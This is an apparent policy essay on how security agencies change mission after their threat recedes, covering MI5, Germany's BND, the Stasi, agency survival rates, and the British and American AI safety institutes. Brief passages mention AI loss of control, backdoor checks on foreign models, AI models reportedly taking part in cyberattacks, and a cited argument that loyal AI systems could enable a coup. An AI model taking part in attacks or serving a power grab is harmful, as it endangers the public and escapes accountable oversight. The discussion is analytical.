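| Vietnam War | $460 billion (1968) | $291 billion (1976) | 37% | 43% (1968 to 1979) |
| Cold War | $437 billion (1989) | $305 billion (1998) | 30% | 36% (1987 to 2000) |

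The defence cuts after the Cold War were surprisingly similar to those after Korea and Vietnam. In 1998 the United States spent about 5 percent more on defence than it had in 1976, with a third fewer troops. When the two earlier wars ended, the Soviet Union was still there, so the United States saved only the cost of the fighting. One might have expected a much deeper cut in the 1990s, because the enemy that had justified most of the peacetime force was gone.

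That comparison is partly unfair, because by 1998 each soldier cost much more in pay, benefits and equipment. As a share of the economy, defence spending was at its lowest since the Second World War. A taxpayer would probably care most about this share, but a planner deciding how large a military the country needs would look at the forces themselves.

Officials had tried to avoid repeating the demobilization of 1945. Dick Cheney often quoted a 1948 warning from James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, that the country had "scrapped our war machine" after its victory and then had to rearm. Snider found no official document that called the cuts of 1989 to 1991 a "demobilization," and nobody he interviewed offered the word either. The memory of 1945 may have done more to limit the cuts than the missions against drugs or terrorism did.

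### Whether the cuts would have gone deeper

The new missions appear not to have saved the budgets. In January 1990, two months after the Berlin Wall opened, the Bush administration planned to give the Defense Department $312 billion in 1995. The department got $256 billion, 18 percent less than planned, even though it had by then taken on drug trafficking, peacekeeping and regional wars.

Later plans offer some evidence that the new missions protected the budget. In March 1993 the new Clinton administration planned to spend $233 billion on the department in 1997. Aspin published the two-war standard that September, and subsequent plans repeatedly raised the 1997 figure, until the department ended up with $258 billion. New missions may be one reason the cut was smaller than Clinton had intended. But Republicans, who generally wanted more defence spending, had since won control of Congress,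 and the operation in Bosnia also had to be paid for.

Intelligence did somewhat better than the rest of defence. According to *The Cost of Intelligence*, other defence spending rose by 40 percent between 1980 and 1986, then fell 31 percent from that peak, to 4 percent below its 1980 level. If intelligence spending had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about $4 billion a year lower by the mid-1990s, in 2003 prices. The Cato Institute's proposal to cut it by a third in 1995 would have left about $18 billion a year, but spending stayed at nearly $27 billion.

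The commission's interviews suggest that budgeting habits, rather than the new missions, explain those $4 billion. Most defence secretaries since 1980 had started from the previous year's intelligence budget, considered whether defence as a whole was rising or falling, and then treated intelligence a little more generously. This habit began when the Soviet Union was the main target and continued afterwards. The commission looked for a better way to decide how much intelligence was enough but could not find one. It could not rely on commanders' wishes, because their demand for information about the battlefield was potentially unlimited. It could not rely on other officials' requests either, because those officials admitted, as Kober had suspected, that they would ask for less if they had to pay.

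To choose between the two readings, one would have to compare units that depended equally on the Soviet threat in 1989, only some of which later got new missions. If the units with new missions kept much more of their money and staff than the others, the missions probably protected them. Southern Command and the commands that watched Soviet submarines are a poor pair because their work was already so different. Two groups of CIA analysts would be better, one moved to weapons proliferation and the other left on Russian industry, but the agency has not published budgets that detailed.

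The 17.5 percent staff cut is a rougher test. Congress applied it across the board, so agencies that took up terrorism or drugs were not exempt. This counts against the idea that new missions protected particular agencies, but Congress might have cut all of them more deeply if they had had nothing new to do. The most useful evidence would be a record of how the two sides arrived at 17.5 percent, and whether anyone who had wanted a deeper cut gave way after hearing about the new threats.

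## How mandates were widened, limited and ended

A legislature can cut an agency's budget and widen its powers in the same year, because a law that lets officers bug more houses costs little to pass. Britain and Germany both gave their security agencies new work in the 1990s. Parliamentary debates and a long court judgment record much of the argument about it.

### How MI5 won the lead against the IRA

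On 8 May 1992 the Home Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told the House of Commons that MI5 would replace the Metropolitan Police Special Branch as the lead agency for intelligence on Irish republican terrorism in Great Britain. According to the official record, Hansard's *HC Deb 08 May 1992 vol 207 cc297-306* (1992), MI5 already led intelligence work against loyalist and international terrorism, and against the IRA overseas. Clarke called the police's role "an accident of history" dating from Irish bombings in the nineteenth century. The change needed no new law, because the Security Service Act 1989 already listed terrorism among the threats MI5 was to counter.

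He also said that MI5 now had people to spare. A source in his department told The Christian Science Monitor that the government was using "a peace dividend arising from the end of the cold war."

MI5 had asked for the job. In March 1992, FECL's *Security Service Tries to Expand Its Role*, an article in a civil liberties newsletter, reported that Stella Rimington, who was about to become head of MI5, was leading an effort to persuade ministers to give it the role. It also reported that senior police officers feared "the thin end of the wedge". The newsletter relied on unnamed sources in the middle of a quarrel, and the police had a motive to describe the proposal as a power grab. But *Turf war*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, also says MI5 campaigned for the role. Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, says the service needed the role to finish turning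 itself into a counter-terrorist agency.

The opposition's best argument drew on the findings of a former head of MI6. Barry Sheerman, speaking for Labour, pointed out that Sir Christopher Curwen had reviewed the question in 1990 and 1991, and had concluded both times that MI5 should have no more than a strictly limited and subordinate role. Sheerman added that MI5 could not arrest anyone and had little experience of preparing evidence for a trial. He wanted a national intelligence service within the police instead. Clarke replied that there was a more recent report on the matter, but he did not say what its recommendations were.

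Curwen had no police job to protect, so his advice is harder to dismiss than Special Branch's complaints. Andrew says, however, that MI5's successes against the IRA in continental Europe had strengthened its claim. Ministers also badly wanted better warning of attacks after an IRA mortar bomb landed in the Downing Street garden during a cabinet meeting in February 1991.

MI5 was losing its main target when it lobbied for a rival's work, and it got that work against independent advice. This is stronger evidence for the self-preservation view than anything Robert Gates did at the CIA. However, the work was necessary, and MI5 was already doing much of it elsewhere. The police also remained responsible for arrests and prosecutions, and the change was slow. After the IRA's attack on the City of London in April 1993, McKittrick and Kirby reported in *The Bishopsgate Bomb* that some sources expected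 the handover to take many more months.

### The Security Service Act 1996

According to Statewatch, Clarke wrote to Tony Blair, then Labour's home affairs spokesman, to assure him that the change did not foreshadow a role for MI5 against organised crime. In October 1995 the Prime Minister, John Major, proposed such a role at his party's conference.

By then the IRA had been on ceasefire for more than a year, and MI5 could lose the work it had won in 1992. When Michael Howard, Clarke's successor as Home Secretary, presented the Bill in January 1996, the Labour MP Chris Mullin asked whether MI5 was simply "running out of threats".

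Howard answered that there were still far too many threats, but that if MI5 did have spare capacity, the country should use it against organised crime.

Hansard's *HC Deb 10 January 1996 vol 269 cc215-303* (1996) shows the front benches of both main parties agreeing to widen a security agency's mandate while saying that the new problem, organised crime, was not strictly a matter of national security. Securitization theory would instead predict claims about national survival. Howard said that organised criminals did not "necessarily pose a threat to national security", though they could do serious damage to society. Jack Straw, who led for Labour, said that organised crime did not yet threaten the security of the United Kingdom, but supported the principle of the Bill. Tom King, the Conservative who chaired the Intelligence and Security Committee, came closer to the language of emergency when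 he compared complacency about crime with Britain's failure to see the danger in the 1930s.

Howard insisted that MI5 would get no new powers, only the ability to use its existing ones in a new field. This was technically true, since MI5 could already ask a minister for a property warrant, which allows officers to enter a building and plant a microphone. But the Bill let it seek these warrants in the United Kingdom to investigate serious crime. Serious crime included any conduct for which a first offender could expect at least three years in prison, and crimes by a large number of people with a common purpose. King warned that the three-year test could cover a series of burglaries or a mugging.

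MPs worried most that MI5 would choose its own targets. The Intelligence and Security Committee had described MI5 as essentially "self-tasking", unlike MI6 and GCHQ, and wanted the law to say that it would work in support of the police. The Bill said only that MI5 would act in support of "the prevention and detection of serious crime". Howard at first defended this wording because he feared that a tighter version would give defendants grounds to challenge their convictions. But the *Security Service Act 1996*, which became law that July, says that MI5 acts in support of "the activities of police forces and other law enforcement agencies". The head of the National Criminal Intelligence Service, a police body, coordinated the work from October, according to Statewatch's *MI5*.

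Howard said that MI5 would fund its new mandate from its existing budget, that few officers would work on it at first, and that much would depend on the ceasefires in Northern Ireland. A month after the debate, the IRA ended its ceasefire by bombing London's Docklands. Parliament still passed the Bill, although the end of the ceasefire had weakened the main reason for thinking that MI5 had officers to spare.

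### Why MI5 gave up crime

Serious crime never became a large part of MI5's work. In 2004/05 it took about 2 percent of the service's resources, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2005–2006* (2006). Over the previous two years, the share of MI5's effort spent on international terrorism had risen from about a third to 52 percent.

In April 2006 the government opened the Serious Organised Crime Agency, which combined two national police bodies with customs and immigration investigators. MI5 had already suspended most of its crime work to put more people onto terrorism. The new agency did not push MI5 out, but it made it easier for MI5 to suspend the rest of that work the same month.

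In January 2007 MI5 said that it would probably be "quite slow to get back into serious crime work", according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2006–2007* (2008). The committee worried that important work outside counter-terrorism was suffering, and suggested separate funding to protect it.

MI5 was growing quickly at the time, by its own account from about 2,000 staff in September 2001 to about 3,600 in 2010–11. It therefore sought new work when it had too little to do, and dropped a mission when it had plenty of money and too much to do. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI had been similarly selective about its work. But Parliament never removed the crime function from the 1989 Act, and has since updated the clause to mention the National Crime Agency, which replaced the Serious Organised Crime Agency in 2013.

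### How Germany's mass interception worked

Article 10 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects the secrecy of letters and telephone calls. A 1968 law allowed two kinds of exception. The authorities could monitor individuals suspected of certain serious crimes against the state. The Federal Intelligence Service, or BND, could also carry out "strategic surveillance", searching international communications for signs that someone was preparing to attack West Germany.

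Strategic surveillance was a warning system that covered only places from which an attack might come, in practice the territory of the Warsaw Pact. The BND generally could not use what it learned about people against them, with exceptions for some serious crimes. By the end of 1991 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and very little remained of the threat the system was meant to detect.

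In 1994 the parliamentary groups of the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats introduced a crime bill that gave the BND more to do. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999), the law added five dangers to the original one: international terrorism, the arms trade, drug smuggling into Germany, counterfeiting abroad, and money laundering connected with the last three. The bill's sponsors argued that such crimes increasingly threatened the security and functioning of the state. This argument is much closer to a securitizing move than anything Howard said. The groups' sponsorship of the bill does not show whether the idea came from politicians or from the BND.

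To intercept messages, the BND applied for an order that specified a danger, and a federal minister issued it with the consent of a panel of members of parliament. Receivers in Germany then picked up international communications that travelled by satellite or radio, and the BND selected those that contained its search terms. The name of a chemical used in nerve gas, for example, might pick out a message about an illegal export. Search terms had to suit the danger named in the order, and they could not single out a particular telephone line unless it belonged to a foreigner abroad.

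The BND could not tap cables for the five new dangers. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany*, a case on the same law that the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2006, the German government argued that only about 10 percent of telecommunications had been wireless at the time and therefore open to monitoring for these dangers.

The 1994 law's more important change was to end the general ban on using personal information from the search against the people concerned. A system for warning the government about armies could now supply leads for criminal investigations. If there were factual grounds to suspect someone of any of a long list of crimes, the BND had to pass the information to the police, prosecutors, customs investigators or other agencies that needed it.

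The Federal Constitutional Court recorded that the BND had evaluated 204 intercepted messages on terrorism and drugs and passed none of them to another agency. The BND did pass on 17 messages on other subjects, all to customs investigators. In spring 1998 the interception orders for terrorism and drugs lapsed because the results were so poor.

### What the Constitutional Court struck down

A law professor, the newspaper Tageszeitung and others challenged the 1994 law. On 14 July 1999 the court upheld most of the new grounds for interception but rejected much of what the law allowed the agencies to do with the results.

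| Part of the law | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Searching for information on terrorism, the arms trade, drug smuggling and related money laundering | Allowed |
| Searching for information on counterfeiting abroad | Unconstitutional |
| Passing personal information to the police and other agencies | Allowed in principle, but the law's rules were too loose |
| Not telling people about the monitoring if the agencies deleted the information within three months | Unconstitutional |
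| Independent oversight | Had to cover every stage of the process |

The court reasoned that the constitution protects a conversation even after the state has lawfully overheard it. An agency that collects information for one purpose must label it, and generally may use it only for that purpose. Parliament can allow another use only through a clear law and for a public interest that outweighs the intrusion. The court also held that the federal parliament could not give the BND powers aimed at preventing or prosecuting crime as such, though the BND could study the drug trade to inform the government.

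The court allowed the BND to share information under tighter conditions. The Independent made the ruling sound stricter than it was by reporting that the BND could listen to anyone's international calls as long as it did not pass its findings to the local police.

The bill's sponsors had presented five kinds of crime as dangers to the state, and parliament had agreed. The court, which unlike parliament had to give reasons, then decided that counterfeiting abroad was not serious enough to justify the same measures as an armed attack. It thus acted as a second audience for the sponsors' claims, a role that securitization theory rarely covers.

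The BND's powers grew after the ruling. In 2001 parliament rewrote the law to meet the court's objections and also let the BND search cable traffic. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about the 1994 version of the law as inadmissible. Later the BND gained the power to search for cyberthreats. In its *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024), the Federal Constitutional Court said that this power intruded on people's communications far more severely than those it had examined in 1999, because of how people now communicate. The court also ruled against the BND over its surveillance of foreigners abroad (Etteldorf, 2020, *Federal Constitutional Court upholds journalists’ complaint*). The court has repeatedly made the government justify and redraft these powers, but the list of permitted subjects is longer than it was in 1994.

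### Three bodies that closed

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and nearly twice as many informers. That November, a week after the Berlin Wall opened, the government renamed it the Office for National Security. In December, after citizens occupied Stasi offices to stop officers from destroying files, the government promised to replace the agency with two smaller services, one for foreign intelligence and one to protect the constitution.

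The ruling party also found a new threat for the domestic service to fight. In late December someone painted neo-Nazi slogans on the Soviet war memorial in Berlin's Treptow district. The party held a huge demonstration there on 3 January 1990, and its leader, Gregor Gysi, called for a service to protect the constitution. Many East Germans suspected that the Stasi had painted the slogans, though nobody has proved it. Neo-Nazis did exist in East Germany, but the public no longer believed the party's warnings. The government dropped its plan for the new service within days, and on 15 January a crowd stormed the Stasi's headquarters.

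The Stasi tried goal succession and failed. It closed because the party it served had lost the power to protect it. The end of East Germany was not the cause, since the country lasted until October.

The Warsaw Pact also ended before the state behind it, and while NATO, its official founding threat, still existed. In June 1990 the members agreed to turn the pact into an alliance of equals, but Hungary already wanted to leave, and East Germany left that September. After Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland pressed for a quick end. The members closed the military command in March and signed an agreement in Prague on 1 July to end the rest of the pact, almost six months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Moscow had held the pact together by force, and once Mikhail Gorbachev would no longer do so, the other members had little reason to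 stay. NATO's members, by contrast, chose to keep their alliance after its enemy had gone.

The Western European Union was a defence pact of West European countries that grew out of a 1948 treaty. For most of the Cold War, NATO did the work that it might have done. In 1992 the pact's members gave it a new purpose in humanitarian and peacekeeping missions, and it later ran a small police operation in the Bosnian city of Mostar. But in 1999 the European Union's governments decided to take over this work, and the transfer was largely complete by 2002. The Western European Union kept little more than its mutual defence promise, a small staff and a parliamentary assembly. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, contained its own defence promise. The Western European Union's members then agreed to close it, and it shut in June 2011.

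Finding a new mission did not save it, because another organisation with many of the same members wanted that mission too. It still did not close until about ten years after it had lost most of its work.

### How often government agencies die

Three closures are too few to show how common such endings are. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known attempt to find out in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 organisations that existed within American federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. The annual rate at which the organisations ended was roughly half the failure rate of American businesses. Other agencies often took over the work of the 27 that had ended.

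In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 percent of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. He thought politics was a major cause, because agencies were in more danger when their opponents came to power.

The two results differ mainly because Kaufman compared lists from two dates, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1945 appeared on neither. Suppose a government has 100 permanent bureaus and creates 50 temporary ones that open and close between the two dates. Kaufman's method would show that every agency had survived, while a study of new agencies, like Lewis's, would show that every one had died. Kaufman's organisations had also lasted until 1923, by which time many weaker ones had presumably disappeared, and they sat inside large departments. Lewis included independent agencies and many younger bodies. The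 results also depend on whether an agency that merges with another or changes its name counts as dead, which is easy to decide for the Stasi's change of name in November 1989 but harder for many reorganisations.

Lewis's figure is the better guide to a new agency's prospects, but Kaufman's may be closer for an old one. At Kaufman's rate, an established agency had only about a 3 percent chance of closing in any ten years, whether or not it had lost an enemy. The CIA was 44 years old when the Soviet Union dissolved, so its survival through the 1990s is less surprising than it seems.

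### What stopped the expansion

A competing agency was a fairly weak check on a mandate, because someone with authority over both bodies had to choose the alternative it offered. Special Branch had more than a century of experience and the support of a former head of MI6, but it lost to MI5 in 1992 because the Home Secretary preferred MI5. The Serious Organised Crime Agency took over in 2006 from a service that was already withdrawing. The European Union did displace its rival, but only because governments that belonged to both organisations decided that it should.

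More urgent work did more than any critic to stop MI5's work against crime, but the law stayed the same, so MI5 could resume that work without asking Parliament if terrorism declined. The German court did remove powers from the law, but only five years after it had passed, and only because someone had brought a complaint. The collapse of East Germany's ruling party ended the Stasi completely, but no democratic government would want to depend on that kind of check.

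The German interception orders had a more ordinary safeguard, an expiry date. Officials deciding whether to renew them in 1998 had to consider whether listening for drug smugglers had produced anything, and they let the orders lapse. A sunset clause makes a law expire in the same way unless it is renewed. The Pentagon's drug surveillance, which also achieved little, had no such deadline.

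## How existing AI safety bodies have already changed mission

MI5 needed an Act of Parliament before it could investigate organised crime, but no law sets out the work of the two best-known AI safety bodies, so their governments can change their missions with a press release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, after two name changes, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both are small offices that test the most capable AI models, often before companies release them, to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks.

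### Britain drops the word "safety"

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up with £100 million earlier in 2023. The institute's first plan covered dangerous capabilities (such as help with weapons or hacking), effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control over them.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer links with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks.

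Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and this was mostly true. Its plan had included weapons and hacking from the start. The AI Security Institute still works on loss of control and describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has also kept some of its research on society, including large experiments on how AI models persuade people. The main addition was a team on crime. The institute was hiring as fast as it could when it added this team, whereas ministers gave MI5 a role against crime in 1996 partly to find work for spare officers.

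### The American centre gets a new job

The Biden administration put its AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. The institute had an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki entry.

In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

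The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" may exclude loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. Lutnick also told the centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign models for hidden backdoors, and help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

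By March 2026 the centre described itself mainly in terms of its new work. In slides published by NIST (2026), its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed five focus areas. Three were spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China, while the other two concerned secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The slides give little sign that the centre was also testing for dangerous capabilities, yet by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Edwards (2026). Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were able to do.

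This was a bigger change than Britain's. An office that had assessed the risks of a product now also had to help sell it.

The second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, changed little except the vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to use the term. RadarOnline is a gossip site, but official pages support this. NIST's general page on AI, last edited on 30 September, is now called *Super intelligence*, and the centre's list of tasks is essentially the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI".

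### The fight over who tests American models

The White House had been increasing its control over the centre since the spring. In April it forced out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director.

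In early May the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, in classified settings if necessary. White House officials soon had it take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on testing. In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed officials, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

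Cairncross could point to a real danger, because Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was able to carry out cyberattacks, and a public report on such a model might help attackers as well as defenders. But some of his colleagues thought the order told a new group to do what the centre was already doing, and suspected he wanted more control. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the industry.

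OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. Companies don't usually ask for stronger inspectors, but the alternative was a process run by national security officials who might delay a release, while the centre could only advise. OpenAI may have been right about the centre's technical ability, but it also had its own interest in the outcome.

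The administration used export controls to block Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. The centre's findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which depended on Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff and others with access to the president.

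The halt to publication was partial. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and NIST has announced guidance from the centre, under its newest name, on handling incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the halt when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. But neither the assessment nor the guidance evaluates a new American model, and in August members of Congress began asking why the safety reports had stopped. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models that month but did not release it.

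In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of science and technology policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters cited the news site The Information, which also reported a Commerce official's statement that Lutnick himself had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports may describe the same arrangement. If it is informal, Congress will find it harder to examine than a written transfer of authority.

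Meanwhile, others were taking over parts of the centre's job. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that the force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Trump had also asked the companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and some were promoting private evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role that left for government testing.

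### Seventeen days without new models

The White House also interrupted the British institute's work in September 2026, when it asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. The British government had no legal recourse, because the institute cannot compel a company to show it anything without new legislation.

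Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access to AI models. Among other things, they suggest that it help build up the British firms that check AI systems for paying customers, though they accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate first. This sounds like the advice people gave NATO in 1993, to find new work or fade away. Unlike NATO, the institute was at risk of losing its access to the models while the models themselves were becoming more dangerous.

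### What happened to the money

Two published comparisons with the American centre imply that the British institute has an annual budget of $80 million to $90 million, or roughly £60 million to £67 million. The Associated Press puts the American budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriated, and the British budget at about eight times that. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, but it also counts a $10 million loan to the centre from a federal technology fund. The loan is spread over two years, so it brings this year's American total to about $15 million.

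The funding gap is about to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread that evenly over three years, the institute would have 13 or 14 times the American appropriation, or nine to ten times the total including the loan.

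techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, had also requested the increase in its own budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes*. A respected national tester may help techUK's members sell their products, but they don't draw salaries from it. The Treasury also set up a separate £100 million laboratory to use AI to detect biological threats, so the institute did not take on every new task in its field.

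The American centre's appropriation is the same as in March 2024, although its list of tasks is longer. Transformer describes a House bill that would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the House's budget rules allowed. An earlier draft from two members would have authorised $100 million. Writing the duties into law would make it harder for the next Commerce Secretary to change the centre's mission by renaming it, but would not by itself oblige anyone to act on the test results.

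### New tasks and a new warning in November 2026

On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, gave the British institute more to do. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer its expertise to other countries, and support companies with independent evaluations. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

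The institute had just given Burnham reasons for alarm. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) names its directors as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they told him AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that they were highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. The institute's researchers had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they had cut that estimate to under five months, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports.

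The institute helps write the assessments that ministers use to judge how much they need it, an advantage Moynihan complained that the CIA had. Some of the other evidence is harder to attribute to the institute's interests. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Anthropic and OpenAI reluctantly disclosed that their models had taken part in cyberattacks. Reports of attacks can rise because people are looking harder for them, but it would be difficult to argue from any of this evidence that the danger was receding.

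### Political redirection or goal succession

| Change | Who announced or ordered it | Money and powers |
|---|---|---|
| British institute takes the name "Security" and adds crime, February 2025 | Technology secretary | No power to compel companies |
| American centre takes on competition and promotion, June 2025 | Commerce Secretary | Appropriation stays at $10 million |
| American centre told to stop publishing assessments, June 2026 | Cairncross and other officials | Loses much of its public role |
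| American officials drawn towards the White House, autumn 2026 | White House, reportedly at Lutnick's invitation | No new legal powers reported |
| British institute gets more money and international work, autumn 2026 | Chancellor and Prime Minister | Extra £120 million, still no power to compel |

On this evidence, neither body went through goal succession, which requires that the old purpose be achieved or stop mattering. AI models were becoming more capable throughout, and politicians announced the changes, so "political redirection" is a better description.

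The case that the new mission was imposed from outside is stronger for the American centre. A minister's announcement doesn't prove that the idea was his, as the history of President Bush's intelligence review showed. But no agency protecting its own interests would ask to lose its director, withdraw its best news and stop publishing its reports.

Britain's change of name is more ambiguous. Three days before Kyle's speech in Munich, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Political interest in "safety" had declined, though the danger had not. The institute depended on ministers for its budget and on American companies for its models, so it had good reason to want a different name, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, welcomed the change. Whether its leaders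 suggested the name is not publicly known. If they did, it was a mild form of self-preservation. Unlike MI5, which took on mostly new work under its old name in the 1990s, the institute continued most of its existing work.

Lutnick might object to the whole test. He thought the old institute's purpose no longer made sense because it threatened to hold back American companies in the name of security, so he replaced it. But he kept the testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which suggests he thought those dangers were real. Mission creep doesn't fit very well either, since the centre's new tasks were all announced at once.

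Securitization explains more of what happened in Washington in 2026. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. The unpublished framework and the missing reports fit his description, but Congress had not clearly accepted the secrecy, and some members were asking for an explanation.

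### Whether closer ties to security agencies help

The British institute is the best argument for ties with security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back to become its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models, and the American centre with none. Security agencies also have knowledge that testers need. For example, the people best able to judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work often hold security clearances.

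The American centre also had respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but no one was obliged to listen to it. Supporters of the move towards the White House hope it will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Toh also thinks that a focus on national security pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, the kind of subject that the British institute played down in 2025. A civilian office can share what it learns with outside researchers, but analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue under the security agencies. The agencies also have a conflict of interest, because a tester's job is to report a model's hacking ability, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks may see that ability as something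 to use.

Britain's record shows that a testing body can work closely with intelligence agencies and still publish. Those ties may not be what made the institute effective, because it also has more than three times the American centre's staff and far more money. The two bodies may also differ less in their freedom to publish than they appear to. The White House stopped the American reports, and Burnham asked the British institute to release its November letter, which supported the international agreement he was campaigning for. Whether the institute could publish a warning that embarrassed him would be a better test of its independence.

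## What an AI safety body might do if its founding threat receded

No government has yet had to decide the future of an AI safety body after the danger had passed, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that the danger isn't receding, so this section is a thought experiment. The history of the 1990s can suggest what behaviour to watch for, but not how likely it is.

### Three ways the danger could recede

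- A technical fix: Researchers find methods that reliably make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend, even when nobody is checking.
- A stall: Companies run short of money, chips or ideas, and new models stop becoming more capable.
- A halt: Governments agree to ban the most dangerous training, the stage at which a developer gives a model its abilities by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips.

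Each of these outcomes would leave a safety body with some of its old work. After a technical fix, somebody would still have to check that every developer was using it. If progress stalled, existing models would stay in use and might still help hackers, and progress could resume. A halt would create more work than before, because inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was cheating, and the danger would stay low only while they did so.

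A technical fix could even increase the danger of a coup, because better methods of controlling AI might make it easier to build systems loyal to particular leaders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, partly because leaders with loyal AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They recommend that developers check systems for secret loyalties and share advanced capabilities among several institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. A body set up to stop AI from escaping human control could reasonably take up this problem. It would still be goal succession, since the new danger would be people with too much control over AI.

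### A testing office and a licensing authority

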